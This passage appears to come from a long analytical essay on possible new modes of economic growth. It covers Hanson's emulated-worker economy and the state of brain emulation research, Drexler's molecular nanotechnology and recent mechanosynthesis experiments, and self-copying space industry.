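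Hanson worked out the consequences in detail in *The Age of Em* (2016), where an "em" is an emulated person. In his scenario, the economy doubles about once a month, or even faster, mostly because the number of ems grows and less because of innovation. Most ems are copies of about a thousand unusually able people. They live in a few hot, crowded cities full of computer hardware, and their wages barely cover the cost of running them. Ordinary humans no longer work for a living, and most live comfortably on their investments.

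The typical em thinks about a thousand times as fast as a person, so a month feels to it like 83 years. Em managers and engineers would therefore have a subjective lifetime to plan new factories and learn new methods before the economy doubled, which helps answer the objection that they couldn't keep up with monthly doubling. Faster thinking would not be cheaper, however, because the cost of running an em rises in proportion to its speed. Concrete would also take as long to set, and ships would sail no faster. Hanson expects the whole era to last perhaps a year or two before something else replaces it.

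### What neuroscientists have managed to copy

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough account of progress since the 2008 roadmap. The first complete wiring diagram of a nervous system, published in 1986, took 15 years and covered a worm about a millimetre long with 300 neurons. The largest complete diagram by late 2025 covered the central nervous system of an adult male fruit fly, with about 166,000 neurons. An earlier map of a female fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses, took 33 person-years to check by hand.

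Complete maps of mammal brains are much further off. The largest detailed map of mouse brain tissue covers a cubic millimetre, or 0.2% of a mouse's brain. It contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, but people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of a human brain, and people have fully checked just 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

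The fruit fly gives the best evidence so far that a wiring diagram can predict what a brain does. In 2024, Philip Shiu (later an author of the report) and his colleagues built a model of more than 127,000 neurons in the female fly's brain. Every model neuron followed the same rule, adding up its inputs and firing when the total passed a threshold. The researchers adjusted only one number, the overall strength of a synapse. When they activated the neurons that detect sugar, activity spread through the model to the neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube.

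That response alone proves little, because the researchers had chosen the synapse strength to produce it. But the model also predicted which other neurons take part in feeding, and how flies groom their antennae. The team tested such predictions by switching neurons on or off in living flies. Schons, the report's project lead, judges in the 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer* that the model matched real flies reasonably well. This is encouraging for scale separation, since a model at roughly level 4 got some circuits right without any chemistry beyond excitation and inhibition. But the model had no body, most of the simulated brain was inactive, and it couldn't fly, court or learn.

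BAAIWorm, a 2024 model of the worm, simulates 136 neurons in detail and connects them to a soft body with 96 muscles. It crawls in a realistic zigzag and can follow a chemical signal. Other researchers trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without simulating the biology. These networks predicted the worms' brain activity for up to about 20 seconds. Extending that to about two minutes would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

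Researchers can map a fly's brain but still can't emulate a worm, which Schons blames on limited recordings of neural activity. A crawling worm twists so much that software loses track of its neurons, and the best recordings capture about half of them in worms held still and less than a third in worms that move freely. Wiring diagrams don't make up for the missing recordings. When researchers stimulated neurons in the worm's head and measured the effects on 23,433 pairs of neurons, the signals often didn't travel as expected from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses.

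Computing power matters less at present. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 graphics chips. The model took ten hours to simulate five minutes of activity, so it ran at 1/120th of normal speed. Hanson's typical em would run 120,000 times as fast as this simulation. The researchers largely guessed the wiring, extrapolating from a scan of a team member's brain that was far too coarse to show single cells. They gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of the synapses it would really have. The simulation tested the hardware and had little to do with how any particular brain works.

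Schons estimates that about 20,000 better chips could run a model with the simplest kind of neuron at the size of a human brain. Moving data between the chips would still slow the model down.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a Glance* (2025), a summary of the same research, therefore names experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. According to *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 Launched*, no experiment has recorded every signal from more than 95% of the neurons in any animal's brain. In mice, the largest recordings cover about a million neurons, roughly 1% of the brain, and miss individual signals. Recording a whole mammal brain may not be possible for a long time, because the equipment has to work on living tissue without damaging it.

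For human brains, researchers would have to infer how each neuron behaves from its shape and molecules, which nobody can do reliably yet. Hanson wrote in 2008 that adequate models existed for some parts of neurons and that he saw no reason why the rest should be harder. The worm experiments make that look optimistic. If the neuron models do come last, computers will have had decades to get cheaper, and a sudden transition will then be more likely.

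### What a human emulation might cost

The inflation-adjusted cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the first worm wiring diagram to about $100 in recent work on small animals. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammal neurons are harder to trace than a fly's. Schons expects newer methods to lower the price much further. One method swells brain tissue with a polymer until an ordinary light microscope can show its synapses. Another gives each neuron its own combination of proteins, so that software can tell neighbouring cells apart by colour. Google's tracing program PATHFINDER reduces human checking by a factor of about 80.

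With these methods, Schons thinks a first map of a whole mouse brain could cost between $100 million and a few hundred million dollars. Multiplying by a thousand for the human brain gives about $100 billion. Yet he estimates that the first human emulation will cost tens of billions of dollars in total and arrive in the late 2040s, so he must expect mapping to become cheaper still. He adds that it could easily cost ten times more and take 20 to 50 years longer. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also describes human emulation as probably a few decades away.

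Even $100 billion might be a good investment if it produced a skilled worker that anyone could copy. But Schons doubts that the first human emulation will copy a particular person. Researchers will almost certainly have to combine data from many brains, which would give them a generic human brain without any individual's memories. Sandberg and Bostrom treat this as a separate, easier goal. A "species generic" emulation would behave and learn as people do, whereas an "individual" one would also keep most of the scanned person's memories and skills.

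Hanson's lawyer belongs to the harder category, but his economic argument could hold without her. Someone could educate a generic emulation once, for 20 or 30 subjective years, and then copy it. At a thousand times human speed, 25 years of schooling would take nine days. This works only if the emulation can learn, so its connections must change with experience as a brain's do. Schons counts such changes among the essential parts of any emulation, along with hormones and some cells other than neurons, and no existing model includes all of them.

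### Competing with designed software

In his 1994 argument, Hanson assumed that designing intelligence from scratch would be extremely hard, so that computers would match the brain's power long before anyone knew how to program them to think. Sandberg and Bostrom mentioned in 2008 that AI might overtake emulation. Hanson has since argued that emulations would find plenty of work even if designed software had already taken over many jobs.

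He first argues that much of software's advantage over people comes from hardware, because computers have improved enormously while human brains have hardly changed. Emulations would run on the same chips as other software, so they would not have this disadvantage. They might even win back jobs that people had recently lost to computers.

Hanson also argues from the way software is built. Programmers divide large programs into modules that exchange information in limited ways. This makes the programs quicker to write, but they become harder to change as they age. The brain, however, evolved abilities that share and reuse one another's parts. He expects that, for a long time, designing software to match the brain at what it does best would require unrealistically large investments.

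Finally, he doubts that one research team will suddenly discover the key to general intelligence. Advances in computer science have been no more sudden than those in most other fields, so he expects designed software to take over mental work gradually, one kind of task after another. Many tasks would therefore remain for emulations to do, whenever they arrived.

A serious gap in the hardware argument is that emulations may need more chips than designed software, though both can run on the same kind. An emulation has to reproduce the activity of every neuron, including activity that doesn't help with the job, while designed software only has to do the job. Schons compares language models to aeroplanes, which fly without copying a bird's feathers. If software could match a person with the 10¹⁵ operations a second that Erdil and Besiroglu assume, even a level 4 emulation would need a thousand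 times as much computing for the same work.

Modern neural networks also weaken the argument about modules. Developers train one large network on enormous amounts of text and other data instead of programming each ability separately, and the network learns to program, translate and draft contracts using many of the same internal connections. Such a network is closer to Hanson's description of the brain than to the software he contrasts with it, yet building it required no brain scan. AI companies may now be making the investments that Hanson thought unrealistic.

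His doubts about a single breakthrough have held up better. AI has improved fairly steadily, and no team has leapt far ahead of all the others. But even gradual progress could leave no work for emulations. Schons expects the first human emulation in the late 2040s. If METR's time horizons kept doubling every seven months until then, they would double more than 30 times. AI may also bring that date forward. PATHFINDER has already sped up mapping, but Schons doubts that AI can speed up the whole process as much, because so many steps involve handling real tissue.

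Emulation's remaining advantage is that it would copy the causes of human behaviour as well as the results. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary, which could imitate the writer's style and opinions but would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary. An accurate emulation would remember the event or report that it couldn't. It should also handle unfamiliar situations as well as the original person would, which employers still can't rely on designed software to do. It would have the person's skill at handling physical objects too, though it might need time to get used to a new body.

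Hanson thinks his picture of the em economy would still be fairly accurate if emulations earned only a tenth of world income soon after they appeared. Designed software doing most of the other work would probably have raised growth already. But if that software stalled at 90% of tasks, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's example, emulations could take over the rest and turn a temporary boom into a lasting growth mode. The software would have to keep failing at those tasks until a human brain could be emulated, which Schons estimates will take at least another two decades.

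## The case for molecular nanotechnology

Molecular nanotechnology would speed up construction itself, whereas in Hanson's em economy, emulated engineers could plan a new factory in an afternoon but would still wait as long for the concrete to set. Advocates of nanotechnology think a nanofactory could fit on a desk and copy itself within hours. If they are right, equipment might become one of the easiest things in the economy to increase.

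### What Drexler proposed

The engineer K. Eric Drexler developed the idea in a 1981 paper, the popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986) and the technical book *Nanosystems* (1992). He started from living cells, which already build with molecular precision. An enzyme, for example, holds molecules in position so that they react in one particular way. Drexler thought that engineers could eventually build such machinery from other materials and run it under other conditions (Ventura 2026, *Engines of Creation at 40*).

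Chemists usually mix molecules in a liquid and let them collide at random. Drexler's machines would instead use mechanosynthesis, pressing a reactive molecule against a chosen spot on a workpiece, where it would form a bond. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, describe the computer-controlled arm he proposed. It is short and thick to keep it stiff, so that it bends less as heat makes it vibrate. It picks up a tool loaded with a few atoms, transfers them to the workpiece and swaps the empty tool for a full one. Drexler expected an arm to complete about a million operations a second, with as few as one error per trillion.

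A single arm would be too slow to be useful as a factory. Even placing a million atoms a second, it would need more than a billion years to build a gram of anything, according to Phoenix's *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*. At that speed, making a kilogram of carbon products in an hour would take about 14 million billion arms.

Drexler therefore designed a factory with ten stages. Sorting devices pick the right molecules out of a liquid and turn them the right way round. Mills then carry the molecules past one another on belts and rollers and build them into blocks about a thousandth of a millimetre across. Arms join the blocks into larger parts, and bigger, slower arms join those, until the last stage delivers a product weighing about a kilogram. Ten stages are enough because, if every part consists of a thousand smaller parts, ten levels can account for more atoms than a car contains.

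Each machine in this factory does one job, and together they could make the parts for a second factory, so no single machine has to copy itself. The system weighs about a kilogram and makes a kilogram of product an hour, so Freitas and Merkle calculate that it could copy itself in about an hour if it can make all its own components. Drexler's main claim in *Nanosystems* is a little more cautious. According to GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015), he projected production systems that could double the capital stock in under 10,000 seconds, or 2.8 hours.

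### Why smaller machines could copy themselves faster

A small arm has less far to move. If its tip travels at the same speed, an arm a tenth as long completes ten times as many strokes a second. In 1991, Drexler and two co-authors asked readers to imagine a factory "a million times smaller and working a million times faster", in a chapter that appears online as Foresight Institute's *Looking Forward*. (Foresight is an organization that Drexler co-founded to promote nanotechnology.)

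How much this helps depends on what the arm is carrying. Suppose an arm of length L and mass M makes f strokes a second and adds a mass m with each. It handles its own mass

f × m / M

times a second. Shrinking the arm tenfold multiplies f by 10 and divides M by 1,000. If the parts shrink along with the arm, m also falls by a factor of 1,000, and the arm handles its own mass ten times as often. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology gives a gain of 10,000 times, which assumes that m stays the same. That is the right comparison between a large and a small machine that both place one molecule at a time. A robot in a car factory lifts whole doors, so for ordinary industry the tenfold gain is the better guide. Even so, a machine a million times smaller would handle its own mass a million times as often.

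A calculation for a single arm makes the hour-long copying time easier to believe. Thousands of arms would fit in a cube a thousandth of a millimetre wide. If there were only a thousand, each arm's share of the cube would hold at most 180 million carbon atoms, which the arm could place in three minutes at a million atoms a second.

Copying at this speed would soon stop being what limits growth. A one-kilogram factory that doubled every 2.8 hours would outweigh the Earth in under ten days. Freitas (2006), in *Economic Impact of the Personal Nanofactory*, assumed a slower machine, which weighs 10 kg and makes 1 kg an hour, and so needs ten hours to make its own mass. If a fraction s of its output went into new nanofactories, their number would double in about

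T = ln 2 / (0.1 × s)

hours. With s at 1%, that is 29 days. An economy of such machines could double its equipment every month and still use 99% of its output for something else.

### What the figures leave open

Freitas didn't forecast this, because he assumed that owners would not be able to copy their nanofactories. A company has little reason to sell a machine that buyers could copy and use to compete with it. In his example, a nanofactory costs perhaps $10 to make and sells for $4,400. Its products cost about $1 per kilogram, made up of 70 cents for raw material, 10 cents for the machine and 20 cents for taxes, licences and other fees. A good pair of shoes cost about $100 per kilogram at the time, and a laptop about $1,000. Preventing owners from copying the machines would limit growth less than it first appears, since manufacturers could still copy them in their own plants.

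Raw material is a more serious difficulty. The 70 cents would buy a simple gas such as propane. Acetylene, which is chemically more convenient, cost about $18 per kilogram because it is unstable and needs special tanks. Gases that supply silicon cost over $100. In Foresight Institute's *The Spiral of Capability*, Drexler and his co-authors had likewise expected to use bulk chemicals costing tens of cents per kilogram. But most of those chemicals come from oil and gas, so if the number of nanofactories doubled every month, wells and pipelines would have to keep up. A nanofactory that took its carbon from the air would avoid this, but Freitas expects governments to restrict such machines severely, because small ones might spread out of control.

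Estimates of the energy a nanofactory would need differ by a factor of a thousand. Freitas and Merkle give about 100,000 joules per kilogram for Drexler's most efficient mills, 48 million for the bacterium *E. coli* and 100 million for ordinary chemical processes. A nanofactory making 1 kg an hour would therefore draw between 28 watts and 28 kilowatts. If all 8 billion people ran one constantly, humanity's energy use would rise by about 1% at the low estimate and more than tenfold at the high one.

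Waste heat would limit how much nanomachinery could run. A cubic metre of the motors in *Nanosystems* could in principle handle 10¹⁵ watts, so a hundred cubic metres could use all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Foresight Institute's *More energy* quotes Drexler's warning that cooling would presumably rule out running even one cubic metre of them steadily at that power. Freitas estimates that Earth could take the extra heat from at most about 10 kg of active nanomachinery per person without ecological damage, which is one of his nanofactories each. Starting from a single nanofactory and doubling every ten hours, the world would have that many in two weeks.

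This limit is rough, since Earth could hold more machines if they ran cooler or slower. But it suggests that self-copying factories on Earth could bring a huge, brief boom and then stop multiplying. For growth to continue at the same rate, the machines would have to keep getting better or more efficient, or people would have to put them beyond Earth.

There is also no complete design. Phoenix wrote his paper because earlier proposals weren't detailed enough for anyone to judge how difficult or useful a nanofactory would be. In 2025 Drexler released free software for designing molecular machines. One of its examples is a simulated gear that chemists can't yet make, according to Mindplex's *Launching MSEP* (2025). A factory that can make many products also can't necessarily make its own parts. Ventura gives the example of a semiconductor plant, which doesn't manufacture other semiconductor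 plants.

### Hall's forecast of yearly doubling

J. Storrs Hall, a nanotechnology researcher, expects a new growth mode that wouldn't need such fast copying. In Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2*, he objects to Hanson's assumption that the next jump in growth will be about as large as earlier ones. A series of equally large jumps would make growth infinite at a finite date, so he prefers to assume that the jumps get smaller. Growth sped up about 250-fold with farming and 60-fold with industry, which is roughly a quarter as much. If the next speed-up is again a quarter of the last, it would be 15-fold, and output that now doubles every 15 years would double every year.

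Hall's second reason for expecting the economy to double in about a year is that, in his view, a new way of handling information comes first and physical production catches up later. Writing preceded the full development of farming, and printing and science preceded industry. The number of scientific papers was already doubling every 15 years in the 1700s, long before the economy grew that fast. Computing now doubles in performance roughly every year, so Hall expects the economy to grow by 70% to 100% a year once information technology does most physical work as well as most mental work. He thought the change would take about a decade and come some time between the 2020s and the 2040s.

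Hall calls part of this argument "a shot in the dark", and two jumps are indeed too few to establish a rule. His result also depends on using 15 years as industry's doubling time. Hanson fitted 6.3 years for the completed industrial mode, which makes the jumps 246-fold and 144-fold. If the next jump shrank by the same proportion, growth would speed up 84-fold and output would double every 27 days, close to Hanson's own forecast.

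Yearly doubling is nevertheless an easier target for the technology, since a factory could take months to copy itself. The factory might not even have to work with molecules, because ordinary robots could also extend information technology to physical work. Drexler makes a similar comparison with computing in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, calling molecular machinery a second digital revolution.

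### From atomic precision to self-reproduction

People who disagree about nanotechnology often have different machines in mind. Hanson's *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios* orders the possibilities so that each scenario adds one assumption to those before it.

| Scenario | Added assumption | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic precision | Manufacturers can put some atoms where they want them | New products, such as smaller computers, sensors and perhaps medical implants |
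| General plants | Plants that make many kinds of product displace most specialized ones | More variety and faster changes of design |
| Local production | Small general plants in or near homes do most manufacturing | Little spending on transport or factory labour |
| Over-capacity | The plants are so cheap and fast that they usually stand idle | Equipment adds almost nothing to the cost of a product |
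| Self-reproduction | A plant can copy itself in much less than a year | A large and perhaps sudden advantage for whoever manages it first |

None of these steps follows automatically from the one before. Specialized machines usually work faster and waste less, so general plants would outcompete them only if mass production made general plants cheap and switching between products cost little. General-purpose computers outcompeted specialized signal processors this way. Local production also requires plants that can find and repair nearly all their own faults, because a household can't keep an engineer on hand.

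Each assumption up to over-capacity makes goods better or cheaper only once, so, like electricity, it fails the test for a driver. With self-reproduction, however, manufacturing plants can keep making more plants, at a pace set by the copying time. So only this scenario suggests a new growth mode, although Hanson's paper discusses its military and commercial risks and makes no growth forecast.

Over-capacity complicates the argument, because copying plants faster adds nothing if most already stand idle. Hanson expects design, marketing and regulation to account for most of a product's cost by then, as they do for software. Growth would depend on how quickly people or AI could design products worth making, and on services, which already make up a larger share of spending than goods.

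Hanson considers the milder scenarios more likely. In *One NanoDream, Deconstructed* (1996), he had already criticized a popular vision in which every household lives off its own plot of land and a self-copying machine. He didn't doubt that someone could eventually build the machine, but the vision also required free designs to be nearly as good as commercial ones, land to stay plentiful relative to population, and owners to be able to defend their land cheaply. He asked how likely all these conditions were to hold at once.

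### The dispute between Drexler and Smalley

Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, made the best-known attack on Drexler's chemistry. He argued in 2001 that a machine would need many "fingers" to control all the atoms around a reaction. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to release what they held.

Drexler and Smalley exchanged open letters in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003, which Drexler reprints in *Engines of Creation 2*. Drexler answered that his machines have no such fingers, any more than enzymes do. Smalley replied that enzymes need water, and that chemistry in water can't produce materials such as steel or silicon crystals. He asked what chemistry the machines would use if they worked without water. Drexler said that conveyors and arms would bring the reacting molecules together, as random motion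 does in a liquid.

Nobody GiveWell interviewed in 2015 thought the exchange had settled the matter. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences had examined Drexler's work and identified no specific error in his calculations. But it didn't trust them to predict how fast, accurate or efficient real systems could be, and it recommended experiments. Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive, saying it had seen no evidence in the scientific literature that such machines were possible, though its report had only a couple of pages on the subject.

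Drexler now calls the argument about fingers "a pointless, toxic controversy" based on a fantasy about picking up single atoms. He has a point about the fat fingers, since his designs move small reactive molecules attached to a tool. Stickiness is still a fair concern for any such tool, and chemists have recently been able to measure it.

### What laboratories can build

The measurements come from CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company whose researchers include Freitas and Merkle. They use a scanning tunnelling microscope, which normally moves a sharp needle over a surface and measures a tiny current between them. The atoms at the end of the needle are hard to control, so *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes a reversed arrangement. A flat silicon chip replaces the needle, and the surface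 below it holds upright molecules that act as both needles and tools.

*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes using this method to place carbon atoms in pairs. The researchers first remove two hydrogen atoms from the silicon chip's hydrogen coating to create a reactive spot. They strip a protective iodine atom from a tool molecule to expose its carbon pair, and line the tool up with the spot. With the voltage off, they bring the two together in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre and take an image after each step. Eventually the carbon bonds to the silicon, and it detaches from the tool when they pull back.

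This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. The team drew an X out of nine pairs of carbon atoms. They also attached a second pair to one already in place, making a chain of four carbon atoms that nobody had reported before. Building two of these chains side by side takes four transfers, which each succeed between 84% and 97% of the time, so all four would succeed about 70% of the time.

On bare silicon, the same tool was much less reliable. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) found that it left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts and often pulled a silicon atom out of the chip instead. This is the stickiness problem Smalley described. The weakest bond should break when the tool pulls back, but the bonds on either side of the carbon pair are almost equally strong. The team then redesigned the tool to remove silicon. They shortened its legs and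 replaced the germanium atom that held the carbon pair with a carbon atom, which grips the pair more tightly. The new version removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts. Chemists can therefore control which atoms stick together, at least for this tool on this surface.

These experiments counter the claim that positional chemistry can't work without water, but they are far from a working factory. A 7% failure rate is 70 billion times Drexler's figure of one in a trillion. The carbon work takes place in a vacuum at four degrees above absolute zero and uses up a fresh tool molecule for each transfer. The tools come from ordinary chemical synthesis, and nothing the microscope has made can move or build anything.

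Other groups are working faster or with less supervision. A team from MIT, Oak Ridge National Laboratory and elsewhere moved tens of thousands of atoms within a material in minutes, at room temperature (MIT, 2026). Fifty thousand atoms in five minutes would be about 170 a second, while Drexler wants a million a second from each microscopic arm. Oak Ridge researchers have also built an AI system that manipulates individual molecules to make materials, according to AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026). Both results improve control over matter, but neither group has built a machine that could make another.

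Drexler prefers to start with biological molecules, which assemble themselves in enormous numbers. Researchers already fold DNA into programmed shapes and build simple molecular motors. He told GiveWell that the next step could be a printer that works in liquid and builds with biological molecules to an accuracy of about a nanometre. Its products would help make stiffer machines, which would eventually make the hard, diamond-like ones in *Nanosystems*. The physicist Richard Jones also favours starting with biological materials, but doubts that soft machines could ever lead to hard ones.

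For decades, this route was blocked because nobody could reliably design a protein to fold into a chosen shape. Drexler thinks AI has removed that obstacle, first with AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, and then with models that generate new proteins. He still expects a long development process, with several more generations of materials and devices, before anyone can build a nanofactory.

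In *My Critique Of Drexler*, written 27 years after *Engines of Creation*, Hanson accepted that physics allows molecular nanotechnology but found no argument for expecting it to arrive suddenly. He guessed that researchers had come 10% to 30% of the way without progress speeding up, and roughly estimated that the rest would take one to three centuries. That estimate assumes progress continues at the same pace. AI that can design proteins, and perhaps later the machines themselves, could make the wait much shorter.

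But AI able to do that much engineering might already have raised the growth rate of the whole economy. Drexler seems to accept this order of events, writing in his recent essay that "AI is pivotal; physical technologies are secondary", because robotics and automated research would have similar effects to nanotechnology and should arrive sooner. Nanotechnology could still start its own growth mode if capable software were abundant but the economy could grow only as fast as ordinary factories supplied equipment.

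## The case for space industry

If output doubled every month, Earth would soon run out of room for the machines. The heat limit that would stop Freitas's nanofactories after about two weeks applies to other machinery too, because nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, and the Moon and asteroids hold vast amounts of metal, silicon and oxygen. Equipment that could build more equipment there might keep multiplying long after growth on Earth had to stop.

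### How soon growth would fill the Earth

People now use about 20 trillion watts of power. If energy use rose in step with output, then after six doublings of output people would release about 1% as much heat as Earth absorbs from the Sun, enough by itself to warm the planet by roughly 0.7°C. After ten doublings, the warming would be about 10°C. Ten doublings would take more than two centuries at 3% annual growth, but only ten months if output doubled monthly.

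More efficient machines would postpone the problem. Solar panels on the ground would add less heat than other power stations, since the ground would absorb most of that sunlight anyway. But Earth absorbs only about 6,000 times as much energy from sunlight as we use now, which leaves room for fewer than 13 doublings of energy use, and panels would compete with farms and forests for that sunlight.

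Hanson doubts that people need to go to space for sunlight and materials. In a 2008 comment quoted by Econlib (2008), he predicted that people would colonize Antarctica and the oceans "long before" space, because both are far less harsh. This is a good reason to expect industry to spread across Earth first. But if output doubled every month, the expansion into space might follow less than a year later.

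### From O'Neill's colonies to a lunar factory

Gerard O'Neill, a physicist at Princeton, began working on space settlements in 1969 as an exercise for students. In *The Colonization of Space* (O'Neill, 1974), he proposed rotating cylinders with farms, daylight and normal gravity inside. The first would house 10,000 people at L5, a region about as far from Earth as the Moon, where a colony could stay in a stable orbit.

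Almost all of the first colony's material would come from the Moon, because lifting it from there to L5 takes less than 5% of the energy needed from Earth. An electric track on the Moon would throw a nine-kilogram load into space every second. Earth would supply the workers, food, tools, a power plant and hydrogen for making water. O'Neill put the cost at about $31 billion in 1972 dollars, slightly less than the Apollo programme, and thought the colony could be ready by 1988.

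Colonies would then build more colonies. *A Survey of SPS 1976 PRC* (1976) describes a first workforce of 10,000, with 4,000 building new colonies and 6,000 building solar power satellites.

O'Neill later revised his plans to use machines in place of most of the colonists. *Recent Work on Use of Lunar Materials for SPS Construction* (O'Neill, 1980) describes a small lunar plant with an electric launcher, a chemical works and a machine shop. People on Earth would steer many of the machines by radio, despite a three-second delay. The shop would make simple, heavy parts, and rockets would bring electronics and precision parts from Earth.

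The *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review*, which printed the paper, gives about four tons of imports for each 37-ton copy of the plant. After seven doublings there would be 128 plants, and the seventh doubling would need 256 tons from Earth in 90 days. Two years later, at the same pace, a doubling would need about 65,000 tons. Unless the plants could make the imported parts themselves, lunar industry could grow only as fast as rocket launches from Earth.

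Engineers call a system's ability to make all its own parts "closure". It was a central problem for NASA's 1980 summer study, published as *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath 1982). According to Freitas and Merkle, the study's leaders wanted to avoid the controversial subject of fully self-copying machines, but NASA's head, Robert Frosch, insisted on it. Four participants then formed their own team and designed an automatic factory that would start from a 100-ton "seed" on the Moon.

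An earlier NASA working group estimated that machinery that copied itself could make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon in less than 20 years, starting with 100 tons of equipment. Ordinary machinery with the same starting mass would need 6,000 years.

The mathematician John von Neumann had already worked out how a machine could, in principle, copy itself. He pictured one floating in a "sea" of spare parts. It follows instructions on a tape to find the right parts and join them into a second machine, then gives that machine a copy of the tape. His machine relies on ready-made parts, but a lunar factory would have to make its own from soil.

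A factory built from only 18 chemical elements would have to process about 45 kg of lunar soil for each kilogram of machinery. If it used the 84 elements that American industry used in the 1970s, it would have to process nearly three tons per kilogram. Most of that soil would be needed to obtain the last few scarce elements, so importing 5% to 10% of the factory's mass from Earth might be cheaper at first.

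NASA's new leadership chose not to fund the project after Frosch left. Three decades later, Philip Metzger of NASA's Kennedy Space Center and his colleagues proposed starting with machines too simple to copy themselves. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) describes the plan, which was first published in 2013. The first shipment would contain excavators, chemical plants, a metal refinery, 3D printers and robots controlled from Earth. These would build cruder machines, two and a half times as heavy because the first lunar alloys would be poor. Each generation would then make better machines than the last, much as industry on Earth did from the 1700s to the 2000s, but within a few decades.

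Earth would first send whole machines, then boxes of electronics, and later only computer chips. By the sixth generation, the Moon would make its own chips. Metzger and colleagues expected this industry to contain 156 tons of equipment and 60 humanoid robots if it manufactured at half speed. At full speed, it would contain up to 40,000 tons of equipment, about 250 times as much, and up to 100,000 robots.

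This sensitivity is also the plan's main weakness. The full-speed case assumes that each printer makes 0.5 kg an hour, but printers on sale at the time made 0.10 to 0.15 kg. At that pace, a generation might take ten years instead of two. Metzger and colleagues suggest casting metal parts in printed moulds to speed up production. They call their assessment very rough, and it leaves out the cost of developing the machines and paying the people who control them. Metzger later estimated in *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) that developing the equipment and running a lunar outpost would take less than 30% of the combined civil space budgets of the countries behind the International Space Station.

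| Plan | Starting mass | Still needed from Earth | Doubling time | Change in one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neill's colonies (1974) | 500,000 tons | 10,000 tons for the first colony | 6 years | +12% |
| O'Neill's lunar plant (1980) | 37 tons | About 4 tons per copy | 90 days | ×17 |
| Freitas and Gilbreath's lunar factory (1982) | 100 tons | Ideally nothing | About 1 year | ×2 |
| Metzger and colleagues' lunar industry | About 8 tons, then more shipments to a total of 12 to 41 | Electronics, until the sixth generation | Under 8 months, once established | ×3 |

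### A higher ceiling or a faster rate

Advocates often make two claims at once, that space would let the economy become much larger and that it would make the economy grow faster. The first is much easier to defend. If space raises the limit on the economy's size by a factor of k, and output doubles every T years, growth can continue for an extra

T × log₂ k

years. The growth rate itself stays the same.

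O'Neill calculated that the asteroids contain enough material for 20,000 times the population of 1974, which is a little over 14 doublings. World population was then doubling every 35 years, so the asteroids would have supported another 500 years of growth at the same rate of 2% a year.

Even with all the Sun's energy, a fast-growing economy would soon reach its limit. The Sun's total output is about 44 doublings above present energy use, enough for roughly a thousand years of growth at 3% but less than four years of monthly doubling. *Limits to growth* (Hanson, 2009) argued that today's growth rates couldn't last another ten thousand years, even if people could use all the matter within a million light-years.

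The growth rate depends on how quickly equipment can make more equipment. O'Neill's colonies would double every six years, almost exactly the pace Hanson expects of ordinary industry once it is fully established. Although the colonies could eventually hold trillions of people, growth at that rate would still belong to the industrial growth mode. Industry built under the lunar plans would grow much faster, and its growth would count as explosive if it came to dominate the world economy, but it would take more than a month to double under any of the plans.

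Most of this speed comes from automation, which people could also use on Earth. A factory that can copy itself from lunar soil could presumably copy itself more easily in Nevada, with richer ores, air to breathe and a repair crew nearby. Metzger and colleagues say robotics and 3D printing make their plan possible. Growth also depends on sunlight. In their model, the industry grows to less than a tenth of the size if it has power 40% of the time instead of 70%. They expect about 70% at best, even on a lunar mountain near the poles, while a factory on Earth can run day and night from the grid.

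The best argument for a faster rate is that self-copying factories on Earth would soon meet obstacles that don't exist on the Moon. They would need permits, land that somebody already owns, and power from a shared grid. Industry in space might escape the slowdown that Hanson sees in almost every fast-growing process. Metzger and colleagues calculate that if their industry's energy use tripled every year, it would pass that of the United States 11 years after the fifth generation, and be about a million times larger 12 years after that.

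Greater energy use doesn't necessarily mean greater economic output, however. Machines that make more machines on the Moon are worth little unless they eventually produce something people want. The traditional proposal is to supply power to Earth, but energy accounts for only a small share of what people spend. Even if space industry didn't start a new growth mode, it could still be essential to one by giving automated factories room to expand.

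### What distance costs

In IEEE Spectrum in 2008, Hanson predicted that fast growth would discourage slow long-distance transport and favour local production. This effect could be strong for shipments to Mars. A spacecraft on a low-energy route takes about eight and a half months to get there, according to Do the Math's *Why Not Space?*. If a faster one took eight months and output on Earth doubled every month, the economy would be 2⁸, or 256, times as large when the cargo arrived. A self-copying machine that stayed on Earth could have become 256 machines in that time.

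| How fast Earth's economy grows | Growth during a 3-day trip to the Moon | Growth during an 8-month trip to Mars |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 0.02% | 2% |
| Doubling every year | 0.6% | 59% |
| Doubling every month | 7% | 256-fold |

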